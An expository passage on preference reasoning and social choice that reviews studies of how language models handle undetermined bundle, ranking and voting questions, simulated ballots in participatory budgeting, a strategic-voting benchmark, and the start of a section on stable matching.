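Some bundles can be compared without knowing the gaps. One bundle dominates another item by item if each item in the second can be paired with a different item in the first that she likes at least as much. For example, $\{a, c\}$ dominates $\{b, d\}$ because she prefers $a$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$. *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) proves that one bundle dominates another in this way exactly when every set of additive utilities that fits the ranking gives the first bundle at least as high a total.

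They also give an equivalent test that is easy to program, which goes down the ranking and checks that the first bundle never has fewer items so far than the second.

| Items counted | $\{a, d\}$ | $\{b, c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

Each bundle falls behind at some point, so neither dominates. Of the three ways to split four items into two pairs, this is the only one the ranking leaves undetermined.

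Item-by-item dominance assumes that the items don't affect one another's value. Someone who ranks a mug above a left shoe and the left shoe above a right one may well prefer the pair of shoes to the mug and the left shoe, even though the mug and the left shoe dominate item by item. So if items might affect one another's value, even fewer questions about bundles have a definite answer.

To compare every pair of bundles, we need a further rule. The lexicographic rule is to prefer whichever bundle contains the best item that the two don't share. It therefore ranks $\{a, d\}$ above $\{b, c\}$. Someone who follows this rule values each item more than all the lower ones combined, as with utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (2024) notes that lexicographic preferences are always responsive, meaning that swapping an item for a better one always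 improves the bundle. The rule therefore never contradicts item-by-item dominance, but it also ranks bundles that dominance leaves unranked.

*Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) discusses several other rules that are just as consistent with the ranking. If the drop in value from each item to the next is no larger than the drop before it, $\{a, d\}$ is at least as good as $\{b, c\}$. An "upward" lexicographic rule, which first avoids the worst item, picks $\{b, c\}$.

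### How four models did

In August 2026, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether language models notice when the stated preferences don't answer a question. The study also covers infeasible instances, where no outcome meets the required condition. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 30 questions of each type. The questions involved retrieving an entry from a list, comparing options or bundles, or counting how many people prefer one option to another. Most of the rankings were random, and the researchers made incomplete ones by cutting off the end. An answer to an undetermined question counted as correct only if the model indicated that there wasn't enough information.

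The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models for lists of 50 options.

| Task | Determined | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Find an item or a position | 100% | 50–100% |
| Compare two items | 100% | 43–100% |
| Rank four items | 100% | 0–17% |
| Compare two bundles (complete rankings) | 100% | 0–17% |
| Count people | 0–100% | 0–40% |

The models did best when they only had to notice that something was missing from a list. In the undetermined ranking task, two of the four items weren't on the person's list, so the correct response was to rank only the other two. Three models never did this, and Gemini did it 17 per cent of the time.

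The models also made ordinary reading mistakes when the list was long. With 200 options, accuracy on questions that the stated preferences do answer fell to between 50 and 73 per cent for finding an entry and between 45 and 80 per cent for ranking four items.

The counting results are harder to interpret. Gpt-oss-120b got every count wrong, even with complete rankings. For incomplete lists of 50, 89 per cent of Gemini's wrong counts and 83 per cent of GPT-5.2's matched the count you get by assuming that people prefer any option on their list to any option that isn't on it. Hosseini and colleagues call this assumption unwarranted, but it is a common way to read a list that stops early, and their own allocation tests use a similar convention by treating unlisted options as unacceptable. The counting prompt did not say how to treat missing options, so some of these errors may reflect a different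 convention rather than faulty counting. That can't explain the ranking results, because even under this convention the order of two unlisted options is unknown.

### The lexicographic default

The bundle questions give the clearest evidence, because even a complete ranking of the items may not determine which bundle the person prefers. When one bundle dominated the other, the models always chose correctly, except that gpt-oss-120b scored 85 per cent on incomplete lists. When neither dominated, each model applied the lexicographic rule to at least 80 per cent of pairs, whether the lists were complete, incomplete or contained ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally added up the items' positions in the ranking instead, which can favour the other bundle.

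The models used the lexicographic rule even when it was hard to justify. When Hosseini and colleagues offered a choice between one highly ranked item and a bundle of lower-ranked ones, every model chose the single item every time, including when the bundle contained more than 20 items.

Three further checks suggest that this wasn't an accident of the set-up:

- Describing the ranking in ordinary sentences made no difference to GPT-5.2 or gpt-oss-120b. Neither did replacing the coded items with dishes and asking whether someone would prefer sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. They recognised the gap in at most 2 per cent of 60 questions in each format.
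- The same two models got all the matching determined questions right in this test, so they could read the rankings.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b gave no correct answers to 60 undetermined bundle questions even with the randomness in their output turned down to zero.

The wording of some prompts may have contributed. The researchers told the models to reply "can't decide" if there was "no preference", which could mean that the person has no view. But the person may have a clear preference that the ranking doesn't reveal. The multiple-choice version offered "not enough information", which is clearer, but three of the four models still did not choose it on bundle questions.

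### Opposite errors on partial orders

For partial orders, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models up to 150 comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items the person prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro erred by inventing reasons to choose when no chain of comparisons connected the two items, while GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b missed connecting chains and concluded that the items couldn't be compared.

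The most common invented reason was a count of how many other items each item beats or loses to. This accounted for 87 per cent of Claude's unsupported answers and 30 per cent of Gemini's. In the four-option example, this method picks $b$ over $d$ because $b$ beats $c$ and $d$ beats nothing, but the ranking $a \succ d \succ b \succ c$, which puts $d$ above $b$, fits everything the person said. In another 30 per cent of its unsupported answers, Gemini assumed that the input contained a typing error and corrected it to create a chain. In the remaining 40 per cent, it acknowledged that there was no chain but chose an item anyway.

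The table shows accuracy with 150 comparisons. In the determined questions, the items were connected by a chain of length nine.

| Model | Determined | Undetermined | Determined, with "not enough information" as an option | Undetermined, with the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
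| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 does very well on undetermined questions, but its overall results are not very different from those of a program that always replied "not enough information", which would score 100 per cent on these questions and zero on the others. It seems to fail because it stops searching too early. With the same number of comparisons, it found all chains of length three but 80 per cent of those of length five.

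Adding the "not enough information" option clearly succeeded only for Gemini. Claude went from always choosing an item to choosing one too rarely, though its average over the two kinds of question rose from 50 to 67 per cent. The averages for GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b fell slightly, to 55 per cent each.

### Prompts, examples and code

On some of the study's tasks, adding "if known" to a question made models recognise more often that the stated preferences did not answer it. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer usually had a larger effect, but the difference between the free-form and multiple-choice formats was significant in only about half of the undetermined cases.

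How a question is asked can also hide uncertainty that a model would otherwise report. Tomas, from the town in the first section, ranks the library first and the garden and the pool tied for second, so whether the garden is among his top two depends on how the tie is broken. When questions like this offered "uncertain" as an answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 63 per cent of the time and Gemini never did. When the researchers asked for a list of the top options and then a yes or no, every model answered yes at least 90 per cent of the time.

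Hosseini and colleagues also tried warnings and worked examples on bundle questions. The table gives their results for two models.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2, determined | GPT-5.2, undetermined | gpt-oss-120b, determined | gpt-oss-120b, undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "Not enough information" option | 97% | 0% | 83% | 37% |
| General warning not to assume an answer | 43% | 80% | 73% | 63% |
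| Warning about bundles in particular | 73% | 27% | 27% | 93% |
| Worked examples | 93% | 10% | 97% | 83% |

The general warning made GPT-5.2 decline most undetermined questions, but it also stopped the model from correctly answering more than half of the determined ones. Gemini changed in much the same way, with accuracy falling from 100 to 47 per cent on determined questions and rising from 0 to 93 per cent on undetermined ones. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting shifts errors from one type of question to the other without removing them. That conclusion is too strong for gpt-oss-120b, which gained 83 points on undetermined questions when given worked examples and lost only three on determined ones.

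But the models did not learn a general skill from the examples. When the examples had the same kind of gap as the question, accuracy on undetermined questions rose to between 83 and 97 per cent for three models, while GPT-5.2 reached 10 per cent. When the examples had a different kind of gap, those three models stayed at zero and GPT-5.2 scored 13 per cent. Users rarely know in advance what kind of gap a question contains, so a designer can't rely on having the right example in the prompt.

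Letting the models write and run code eliminated the errors caused by long lists. But their answers to undetermined bundle and ranking questions were always wrong, because they wrote the assumption into the program. A lexicographic comparison gives the same unsupported answer in code as in prose, though the code version may look more trustworthy. A few lines of code for the counting test would have caught the problem. The models didn't include such a check, although they often wrote one when the task was to find an allocation that might not exist.

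A designer who knows what form the preferences take can write the check and run it before the model answers. The model would still have to turn ordinary language into comparisons, and could make mistakes in doing so, but the check would determine whether an answer follows from those comparisons.

### Missing the gap or ignoring it

A model that gives an unsupported answer may still have noticed that information was missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of two open models, using maths, history, science and medical questions with information missing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned the missing information in 45 per cent of cases but declined to answer in only 19 per cent. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 53 and 21 per cent.

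Telling the models to check first whether they had enough information raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined to 53 and 66 per cent, and lowered accuracy on answerable ones by only about three points. Gu and colleagues then trained the models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The trained models declined 88 and 72 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and nearly always declined when they had detected a gap. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about four or five points. These drops are much smaller than the one the general warning caused for GPT-5.2 on bundles, but the models and questions were different, and a missing number in a sum is probably easier to detect than a missing reason to prefer one bundle.

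Training models to reason at length may make the problem worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-following versions. The reasoning models had more trouble declining unanswerable questions, relative to answering the others, and wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. They needed at most about a quarter of that reasoning to identify what was missing.

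Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 83 people, who recognised unanswerable questions well above chance after seeing examples of answerable and unanswerable ones. Hosseini and colleagues have no comparison with people. It would be useful to know whether, and how often, people also pick whichever bundle contains the favourite item.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Tsvilodub and colleagues studied preferences, and both teams trained and analysed fairly small open models, so their results don't show whether the latest models handle preferences better. The figures for bundles and partial orders describe four models from 2025.

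### The case for a sensible assumption

You could object that these tests penalise helpfulness. If someone asks an assistant to choose between two bundles, "not enough information" may be less useful than a reasonable guess, and the lexicographic rule is sometimes one. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (2020) gives the example of an inheritance of a house, a car and some appliances. An heir may prefer any share with the house to any share without it, perhaps for sentimental reasons, and care about the car only after that. *Almost Envy-Freeness under Weakly Lexicographic Preferences* (2024) cites older work that treats such preferences as a natural approximation of consumer behaviour.

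This is a good reason to make an assumption when the context supports it, as it does for the house. It is a weaker defence of what the models did, because nothing about items labelled C9 and C33 suggests that one matters more than all the lower ones together. The models' preference for one item over 20 is particularly hard to explain as good judgement.

A helpful assistant could also state its assumption, such as "If getting your favourite matters most, take the first bundle", so that the person can correct it. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the models did this by rescoring the undetermined bundle questions and accepting any answer that named the lexicographic rule as an assumption.

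| Model | Only "can't decide" accepted | Stated assumptions also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% |

The more generous scoring raised scores by at most 17 points. The models applied the rule without mentioning it in 70 to 100 per cent of answers. The prompts asked for answers in a fixed format, which may have discouraged explanations, so the models might state their assumptions more often in an ordinary conversation. But proxies usually have to reply in a fixed format too. An auction program that asks which bundle Nadia prefers cannot use a caveat unless its designer has provided a field for one.

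An unstated assumption matters more when the person can't easily notice and correct it. If an assistant recommends the wrong lunch, the person can say so, but if a proxy applies an unstated rule to 300 comparisons of course schedules, the student sees only the result. It is safer for the proxy to return "undetermined" and let the program ask the student, or to compute the outcome under several assumptions and check whether it changes.

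### A test with matched questions

The partial-order results show why a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench, published in 2025, has both. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that a model therefore can't score well on it by declining every question. A test of preference reasoning can pair each question with a very similar one that uses the same information.

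| Information given | Determined question | Undetermined question |
|---|---|---|
| $a \succ b$, $b \succ c$, $a \succ d$ | a or c? (a) | c or d? |
| $a \succ b \succ c \succ d$ | $\{a, c\}$ or $\{b, d\}$? ($\{a, c\}$) | $\{a, d\}$ or $\{b, c\}$? |
| Tomas: $L \succ G \sim P \succ M$ | Is the library in his top two? (yes) | Is the garden in his top two? |
| The three residents' preferences | How many prefer the pool to the market? (two) | How many prefer the library to the garden? |

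For the last question, "one or two" is a better answer than "not enough information", because it reports what is known. The scoring should accept it.

A reader can run the test as follows:

1. Write about 30 pairs of questions for each kind of gap. Keep the lists to ten items or so, so that errors in reading long lists don't affect the result.
2. Work out the answers with a program that searches for chains and applies the counting test to bundles. State in the prompt that the items don't affect one another's value, and say what it means if an option is missing from a list.
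3. Replace the letters with ordinary words in random order. When Gemini met an incomplete list, it sometimes added the missing items in alphabetical order, which could match the answer key by luck.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, and ask it again with the two options reversed.
5. Count a pair as correct only if the model gets both questions right. A model that always picks an option and a model that always declines will both score zero.
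6. Record separately any answer that states its assumption.

If a model gets none of 30 pairs right, its true rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, so small differences between models or prompts mean little with so few pairs.

Designers can also test which rule a model uses. Given six items ranked from $a$ (best) to $f$ (worst), the model is asked to choose between $\{a, f\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. A model using the lexicographic rule would choose $\{a, f\}$, while one that adds up positions would choose $\{b, c\}$, because its total of 5 is better than 7. If the model answers many such questions consistently, the designer will know which assumption to replace with a question to the person.

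Finally, the test should use the same prompt and answer format as the finished system, since both can change the results. If the prompt includes worked examples, they should leave out at least one kind of gap, and the test should cover that kind too.

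## Combining simulated or incomplete ballots in a vote

Filling a gap in one person's ballot can change the result of a vote for everyone. Suppose five people vote under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Two have voted for a and two for b, and the fifth ballot is missing. If a language model fills in that ballot with a vote for a or b, its choice decides the election. The count will be 3–2 either way, and it won't show that one of the winner's three votes came from a model.

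### Possible and necessary winners

*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) studies elections with incomplete ballots. A candidate is a possible winner if they win under at least one way of completing the ballots, and a necessary winner if they win under every way. In the five-voter election, a and b are both possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. If a had led by three votes to one, a would have been a necessary winner, however the fifth person voted. Simulated ballots therefore help decide who wins only when there is no necessary winner.

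A ballot can also be incomplete, like Ruth's from the first section ($P \succ G \succ M$, and $L \succ M$). Three complete rankings fit it. The table combines each one with the ballots from Ines and Tomas. The Borda rule gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, and Tomas's two tied options get 1.5 points each.

| Ruth's completed ranking | Plurality result | Borda points: garden, library, pool |
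|---|---|---|
| $L \succ P \succ G \succ M$ | Library wins | 5.5, 8, 3.5 |
| $P \succ L \succ G \succ M$ | Library, garden and pool tie | 5.5, 7, 4.5 |
| $P \succ G \succ L \succ M$ | Library, garden and pool tie | 6.5, 6, 4.5 |

Under plurality, the library is a necessary co-winner, meaning it wins or ties for first place whatever Ruth prefers. Under Borda, the garden wins if Ruth prefers it to the library. The best question to ask her therefore depends on the voting rule. Her choice between the library and the pool settles the plurality result, and her choice between the library and the garden settles the Borda result.

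As Xia and Conitzer point out, deciding whether to stop asking questions is the same problem as checking for a necessary winner. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda*, add that the check should start from the individual ballots, not from the pairwise totals. In their example, a single voter prefers A to B and has said nothing about C. B cannot win a knockout in which C beats A and B then beats C, because the voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking allows. The pairwise totals alone do not rule out this result. A program that asks a model to fill in each missing comparison separately can create the same kind of impossible ballot.

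Filling every gap with a tie can also create an inconsistent ballot, because incomparability generally isn't transitive, as *Arrovian juntas* notes. On Ruth's ballot, the pool and the garden would both tie with the library, which implies that they tie with each other, but she prefers the pool to the garden.

### How hard it is to find possible winners

With four options and one incomplete ballot, a program can try every completion. Larger elections can be much harder. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) summarises what researchers have proved about rules that give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. A program can check quickly for a necessary winner under all of these rules, but for a possible winner only under plurality and veto (where each person votes against one candidate). Under the rest, including Borda, checking for a possible winner is NP-complete,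 so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Finding possible winners can be hard even when ballots are missing very little. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners Hard* (Dey and Misra, 2016) shows that under Borda the problem is easy if each ballot lacks at most one comparison, but hard if ballots can lack two. Under the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats in pairwise votes, the problem is hard with just one missing comparison per ballot if a tie earns half a point. These results describe the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With a small, fixed number of candidates and equally weighted votes, an exact check is usually practical.

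Xia and Conitzer note that asking whether a group of voters could manipulate an election to make candidate c win, given everyone else's ballots, is a possible-winner question in which the group's ballots are blank. Whoever controls the model that fills in 50 blank ballots therefore has as much power over the result as 50 voters acting together.

Arrow's theorem, as Endriss and Grandi explain in *Graph Aggregation* (2016), limits procedures that produce a whole collective ranking instead of one winner. It applies to rules that rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and that compare x and y using only how each person compares those two. With three or more options, the only way to meet both conditions and always get a complete and transitive ranking is to copy the same person's ranking every time.

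Leaving gaps in the collective ranking avoids having a dictator, but the result may not be very useful. If the town ranked one option above another only when all three residents agreed, it would put the garden and the library above the market and leave everything else open, including the choice between the garden and the library. Endriss and Grandi call a rule an oligarchy if it keeps only what a fixed group of people all accept, and they prove that under certain conditions every rule is an oligarchy. Arrow's theorem doesn't directly cover incomplete individual preferences, although researchers have proved a variant for some kinds of them. Completing the ballots with a model doesn't avoid the problem, because the original theorem applies to complete rankings.

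### How individual errors affect the result

Now suppose a model supplies every ballot. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Of 1,000 voters, 52 per cent prefer a to b, and each simulated ballot has a 0.61 chance of matching the real voter's preference, which is about how often GPT-4o matched individuals' pairwise preferences in PRISM-X when it could read their conversations. If $p$ is the real share for a and $r$ is the chance that a ballot is right, the expected simulated share is

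$$s = pr + (1-p)(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2r-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With these numbers, $s$ is 50.4 per cent. The errors shrink a's lead from 40 votes to about nine, because a has more supporters than b and so loses more votes to errors than it gains.

Random variation can easily erase a lead of nine votes. The number of simulated votes for a has a standard deviation of about 15, so a wins only about six times in ten. Asking 51 randomly chosen voters would identify the right winner about as often. When the race is close, $N$ simulated ballots with independent errors give about as much information about the winner as $N(2r-1)^2$ real ones, which is 48 here.

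Simulating a larger electorate helps if the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, but hurts if the model is biased towards the wrong candidate. In the last column below, the model correctly predicts the votes of 59 per cent of a's supporters and 63 per cent of b's, so its overall accuracy is still 61 per cent.

| Simulated ballots | Chance that a wins, no lean | Chance that a wins, slight lean towards b |
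|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 81% | Under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | Practically zero |

Even with a much smaller lean, b would be the more likely winner in a large electorate, for example if the model were right about 60.5 per cent of a's supporters and 61.5 per cent of b's. A test of individual accuracy would have to be extremely large to detect that difference of one percentage point. The second column is also less realistic, since Zerhoudi found that six models shared more than half of their error on survey questions.

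A wide margin makes a wrong winner less likely. If 70 per cent of the 1,000 voters preferred a, the unbiased model would give it an expected 54.4 per cent and almost always pick the right winner. But the simulation would still make a landslide look like a close race, which matters if anyone uses the margin to measure public support.

### An early test with 24 projects

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It is harder to simulate than a two-way vote because people choose from a long list of projects. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared ballots from 180 university students with 180 ballots simulated with each of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, both now several generations old. The students took part in an online experiment based on Zurich, in which they decided how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs. There were 24 projects, one for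 each combination of four districts, three categories and two costs.

Some of the simulated voters had personas based on the students' survey answers about their district, their favourite categories and how much they cared about cost. The researchers measured the overlap between each simulated ballot and the matching student's by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. They also ranked the projects by total votes and compared the human and simulated rankings using Kendall's tau.

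| Model | Ballot overlap, no persona | Ballot overlap, persona | Collective tau, no persona | Collective tau, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

Each ballot listed five projects, so an overlap of 0.30 means the two ballots shared a little over two. Random choice would give about one. The best collective tau, 0.54, is well above chance, but the students' own rankings from four different kinds of ballot agreed with each other much more closely (0.81 on average).

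Personas made GPT-4 Turbo's choices more like the students' but also exaggerated the students' self-interest. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, and GPT-4 Turbo with personas gave a larger share. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students also considered the community's interests, which their survey answers about themselves didn't capture.

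The researchers also tried to make the ballots more diverse by raising the temperature, a setting that increases the randomness of a model's output. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between GPT-4 Turbo's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no projects in common. The collective tau fell only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. However, these voters had no personas, so their ballots differed only by chance. A voting rule can represent groups with shared interests only if members of each group cast similar ballots, a pattern that randomness can't provide.

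### Whether proportional rules withstand model errors

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) make the stronger claim that fair voting rules in participatory budgeting are resilient to the biases of language models. They used data from a real 2023 campaign in Aarau, Switzerland, which had a budget of 50,000 francs. In a survey before the vote, 3,314 people chose among five hypothetical projects. In the vote, people distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. Of the 1,703 voters, 505 had answered enough survey questions for the researchers to build personas of them.

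Six models cast ballots for these people in runs from 2023 and from April to August 2025. The newest were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The personas could include demographics, political interests, the kinds of project the person supported, and what they wanted from the outcome. The researchers then applied three rules to the human and simulated ballots:

- The greedy rule funds projects in order of their total votes, as long as there is money left.
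- Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters' shares can cover the cost.
- Phragmén's rule is another method that tries to represent different groups of voters in proportion to their size.

Majumdar and colleagues compare two sets of winners by taking every pair of one funded and one unfunded project and counting how many pairs have the same outcome in both sets. This measure is demanding. With ten projects and five winners, a simulation that gets four of the five winners right matches only 16 of the 25 pairs, or 64 per cent.

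The models did badly on individual ballots. Their average agreement with the matching person was 28 per cent on the five survey projects and 5.7 per cent on the 33 real ones. Picking three of the 33 projects at random would match about 8.5 per cent of the pairs in which a person had chosen one project and not the other, so 5.7 per cent may be no better than chance. Agreement was 84.5 per cent in simulated US presidential elections, which had two candidates and personas that included the voter's party.

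Agreement on the winners averaged 69.9 per cent under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which the researchers report as 31.6 per cent higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares usually funds more projects, which can raise agreement. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage fell to 22.8 per cent.

The resilience probably comes largely from how few supporters a cheap project needs under equal shares. With 1,703 voters, each person's share of the budget is about 29 francs. A project costing 500 francs, such as Aarau's "Ways of remembering", can win with as few as 18 supporters if they haven't spent their shares on anything else. A water playground costing 25,000 francs needs at least 852. Many cheap projects will therefore win under almost any set of ballots, including inaccurate ones.

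The researchers' own test without models supports this explanation. They removed 80 per cent of the voters at random and didn't replace them, and equal shares still funded about 83 per cent of the original winners. With 75 per cent removed, an average of 2.3 projects entered or left the winning set under equal shares, compared with 4.5 under the greedy rule. A random fifth of the real voters was therefore enough to find most of the winners without simulating anyone. (Real turnout isn't a random sample, so a low-turnout vote could do worse.)

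The results also depend on what information the personas contain. Removing people's project preferences lowered agreement by 18.1 per cent, more than removing anything else. A small neural network trained on the same personal details outperformed the language models by 1.7 per cent on individual ballots and 2.9 per cent on outcomes. This suggests much of the problem is missing information about the voters, so a newer language model might not solve it.

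A voting rule that withstands these errors may still fail when the simulated ballots are biased against a minority. Suppose 100 people share a budget. Ninety want a park, and ten want a small skate ramp that costs a tenth of the money. The equal shares rule should fund the ramp. A simulator that gives everyone the majority's ballot predicts 90 ballots correctly, but the ramp gets no votes and can't win. A proportional rule protects minorities only if their preferences appear in the ballots, and simulated ballots tend to omit those preferences.

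### Whose abstention the models replaced

Majumdar and colleagues also propose that models could vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain. They tested this with data from 252 people who voted in Aarau and completed surveys before and after the vote. They identified those who seemed likely to abstain because of low engagement (126 people), weak digital skills (115) or low trust in institutions (106), with some overlap. They removed between a quarter and all of the people in each group, then had a model vote on behalf of some or all of those removed.

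They measured recovery, the share of the lost agreement with the full result that the model restored. If removing people lowers agreement from 100 per cent to 80 and the simulated ballots raise it to 90, recovery is one half. In the most favourable case, GPT-3.5 voted in place of 94 of the 126 people with low engagement, or 37 per cent of the whole electorate. Recovery under equal shares was up to 50 per cent higher than when the model replaced randomly chosen voters. Replacing people without any of these traits with a model helped no more than replacing random voters.

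The differences are smaller when measured in projects. Replacing likely abstainers rather than random voters corrected an average of 0.71 more projects under equal shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule. The proportional rules' advantage over the greedy rule in recovery was also modest, at 7.5 per cent, or 6.7 per cent with the same number of winners.

A more basic problem is that nobody in this test had abstained. All 252 people voted and filled in two surveys, so even those with "low engagement" were probably more engaged than someone who ignored the whole campaign. They had also told the researchers which kinds of project they supported. A city doesn't have this information for most real abstainers, and the simulated ballots would be less accurate without it.

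Simulating abstainers is also least reliable when their views differ enough from the voters' to change the result. In another illustrative election, 800 of 1,000 residents vote, 416 for a and 384 for b. If the other 200 have similar views, a is already the right winner and the town doesn't need to simulate anyone. But if 130 of them prefer b, then b should win by 514 to 486. A model that predicts each abstainer's preference with 61 per cent accuracy and independent errors will make b the winner only about 8 per cent of the time. It would need more than 77 per cent accuracy to be likely to correct the result. The errors make the abstainers look more evenly divided than they are, so the simulation understates their support for b.

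The type of ballot is another source of error. When GPT-4o mini voted on behalf of the same people using different kinds of ballot, its choices agreed 74.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.1 per cent for people. The human figure is partly artificial, because the researchers derived the single-choice and approval ballots in the real vote from the points people had given. Even so, a city that simulates abstainers' votes might get different winners depending on whether it asks the model for points or approvals.

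### Strategic ballots

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but a ballot can also misstate a voter's preferences on purpose. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, under any voting rule that lets at least three candidates win, doesn't involve chance, and doesn't let one voter decide every outcome. A language model that knows its voter's true ranking might look for such an opportunity.

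*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark for strategic voting. Each test describes an election with five voters and three to five candidates. The model controls one voter, and the prompt gives that voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. In exactly half of the 600 elections, a false ballot would get the voter a better result.

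An exact checking program, called an oracle, provides the correct answers. It tries every ballot the voter could cast, finds the winner each time, and records which ballots improve on the honest result and which get the best possible result. With five candidates, there are only 120 rankings or 32 approval ballots, so this takes little time. The benchmark scores a ballot only by its effect, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation.

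The four prompts differ mainly in one instruction. The sincere prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the strategic prompt asks it to get the best possible winner for its voter. The civic prompt mentions the importance of honest voting, and the expert prompt tells the model it is a specialist in voting theory. Comparing them should show whether a model that doesn't vote strategically is unwilling or unable.

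The benchmark has no results for language models yet, so it can't show how often they find or miss a beneficial false ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues chose not to estimate this from other studies. They report how well a voter would do by picking a valid ballot at random, as a baseline for later results.

| Rule | How it chooses a winner | Random ballots that improve the result |
|---|---|---|
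| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% |
| Borda | Most points for position | 12.8% |
| Approval | Most approvals | 18.7% |
| Instant runoff | Removes the candidate with fewest first places, then recounts | 29.9% |
| Copeland | Most pairwise wins | 21.7% |

The percentages cover only elections in which a false ballot can help. An honest voter scores zero and the checking program scores 100. The average is 22 per cent, so a model that finds a beneficial ballot a quarter of the time would do little better than chance.

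The benchmark also counts manipulation attempts in elections where no false ballot can help. This measure may overstate how strategic a model is, because any ballot that differs from the honest one counts as an attempt. Under plurality, only first place matters, so a model that accidentally swaps third and fourth place doesn't affect the vote count, but the benchmark would record a failed manipulation. The measure would be more informative if it separated changes that could affect the vote count from those that couldn't.

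One of the paper's examples also shows why a strategic ballot isn't evidence of a true preference. Three people vote under plurality, with ties broken in the order a, b, c. One votes for a and one for b. The third prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes honestly for c, each candidate gets one vote and a wins the tie-break, so she does better by voting for b, who then wins by two votes to one.

Any voter in her position who prefers b to a does best by voting for b, wherever she ranks c. If she votes strategically, her ballot therefore shows only that she prefers b to a, not where she ranks c. A researcher who recorded it as "b first" in a preference profile would introduce an error that doesn't depend on how accurately the model represents the voter.

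The error also carries over if someone reuses the ballots under another rule. In a vote between b and c alone, the same person would choose c. The Aarau comparison has the same problem because voters there knew that equal shares would determine the winners, and some might have voted differently under the greedy rule.

A designer who wants a person's preferences should therefore ask the model for that person's ranking before mentioning a voting rule or other people's ballots, and use ordinary code to apply the rule. A useful check is to ask again with the rule and the other ballots in the prompt. If the ranking changes, the model may be voting strategically, or the extra text may have interfered with its answer. In either case, the first ranking better reflects the model's estimate of the person's preferences.

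## Finding stable matches and recognising when none exist

Unlike a vote, which produces one result for everyone, a matching market pairs members of two groups who have preferences about each other, such as students and colleges, or trainees and employers. The outcome has to meet the designer's condition for every pair at once, and if participants rank some options equally, there may be no outcome that does.

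### Blocking pairs and stability

A matching gives each person at most one partner from the other group. A blocking pair is two people who prefer each other to their current partners, and so have a reason to leave them and pair up. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs.

Suppose three trainees and three employers rank each other as follows, with the favourite first.

| Trainee | Ranking | Employer | Ranking |
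|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bakery, garage, printer | Bakery | Ben, Ana, Cara |
| Ben | garage, bakery, printer | Garage | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Cara | bakery, printer, garage | Printer | Ana, Ben, Cara |

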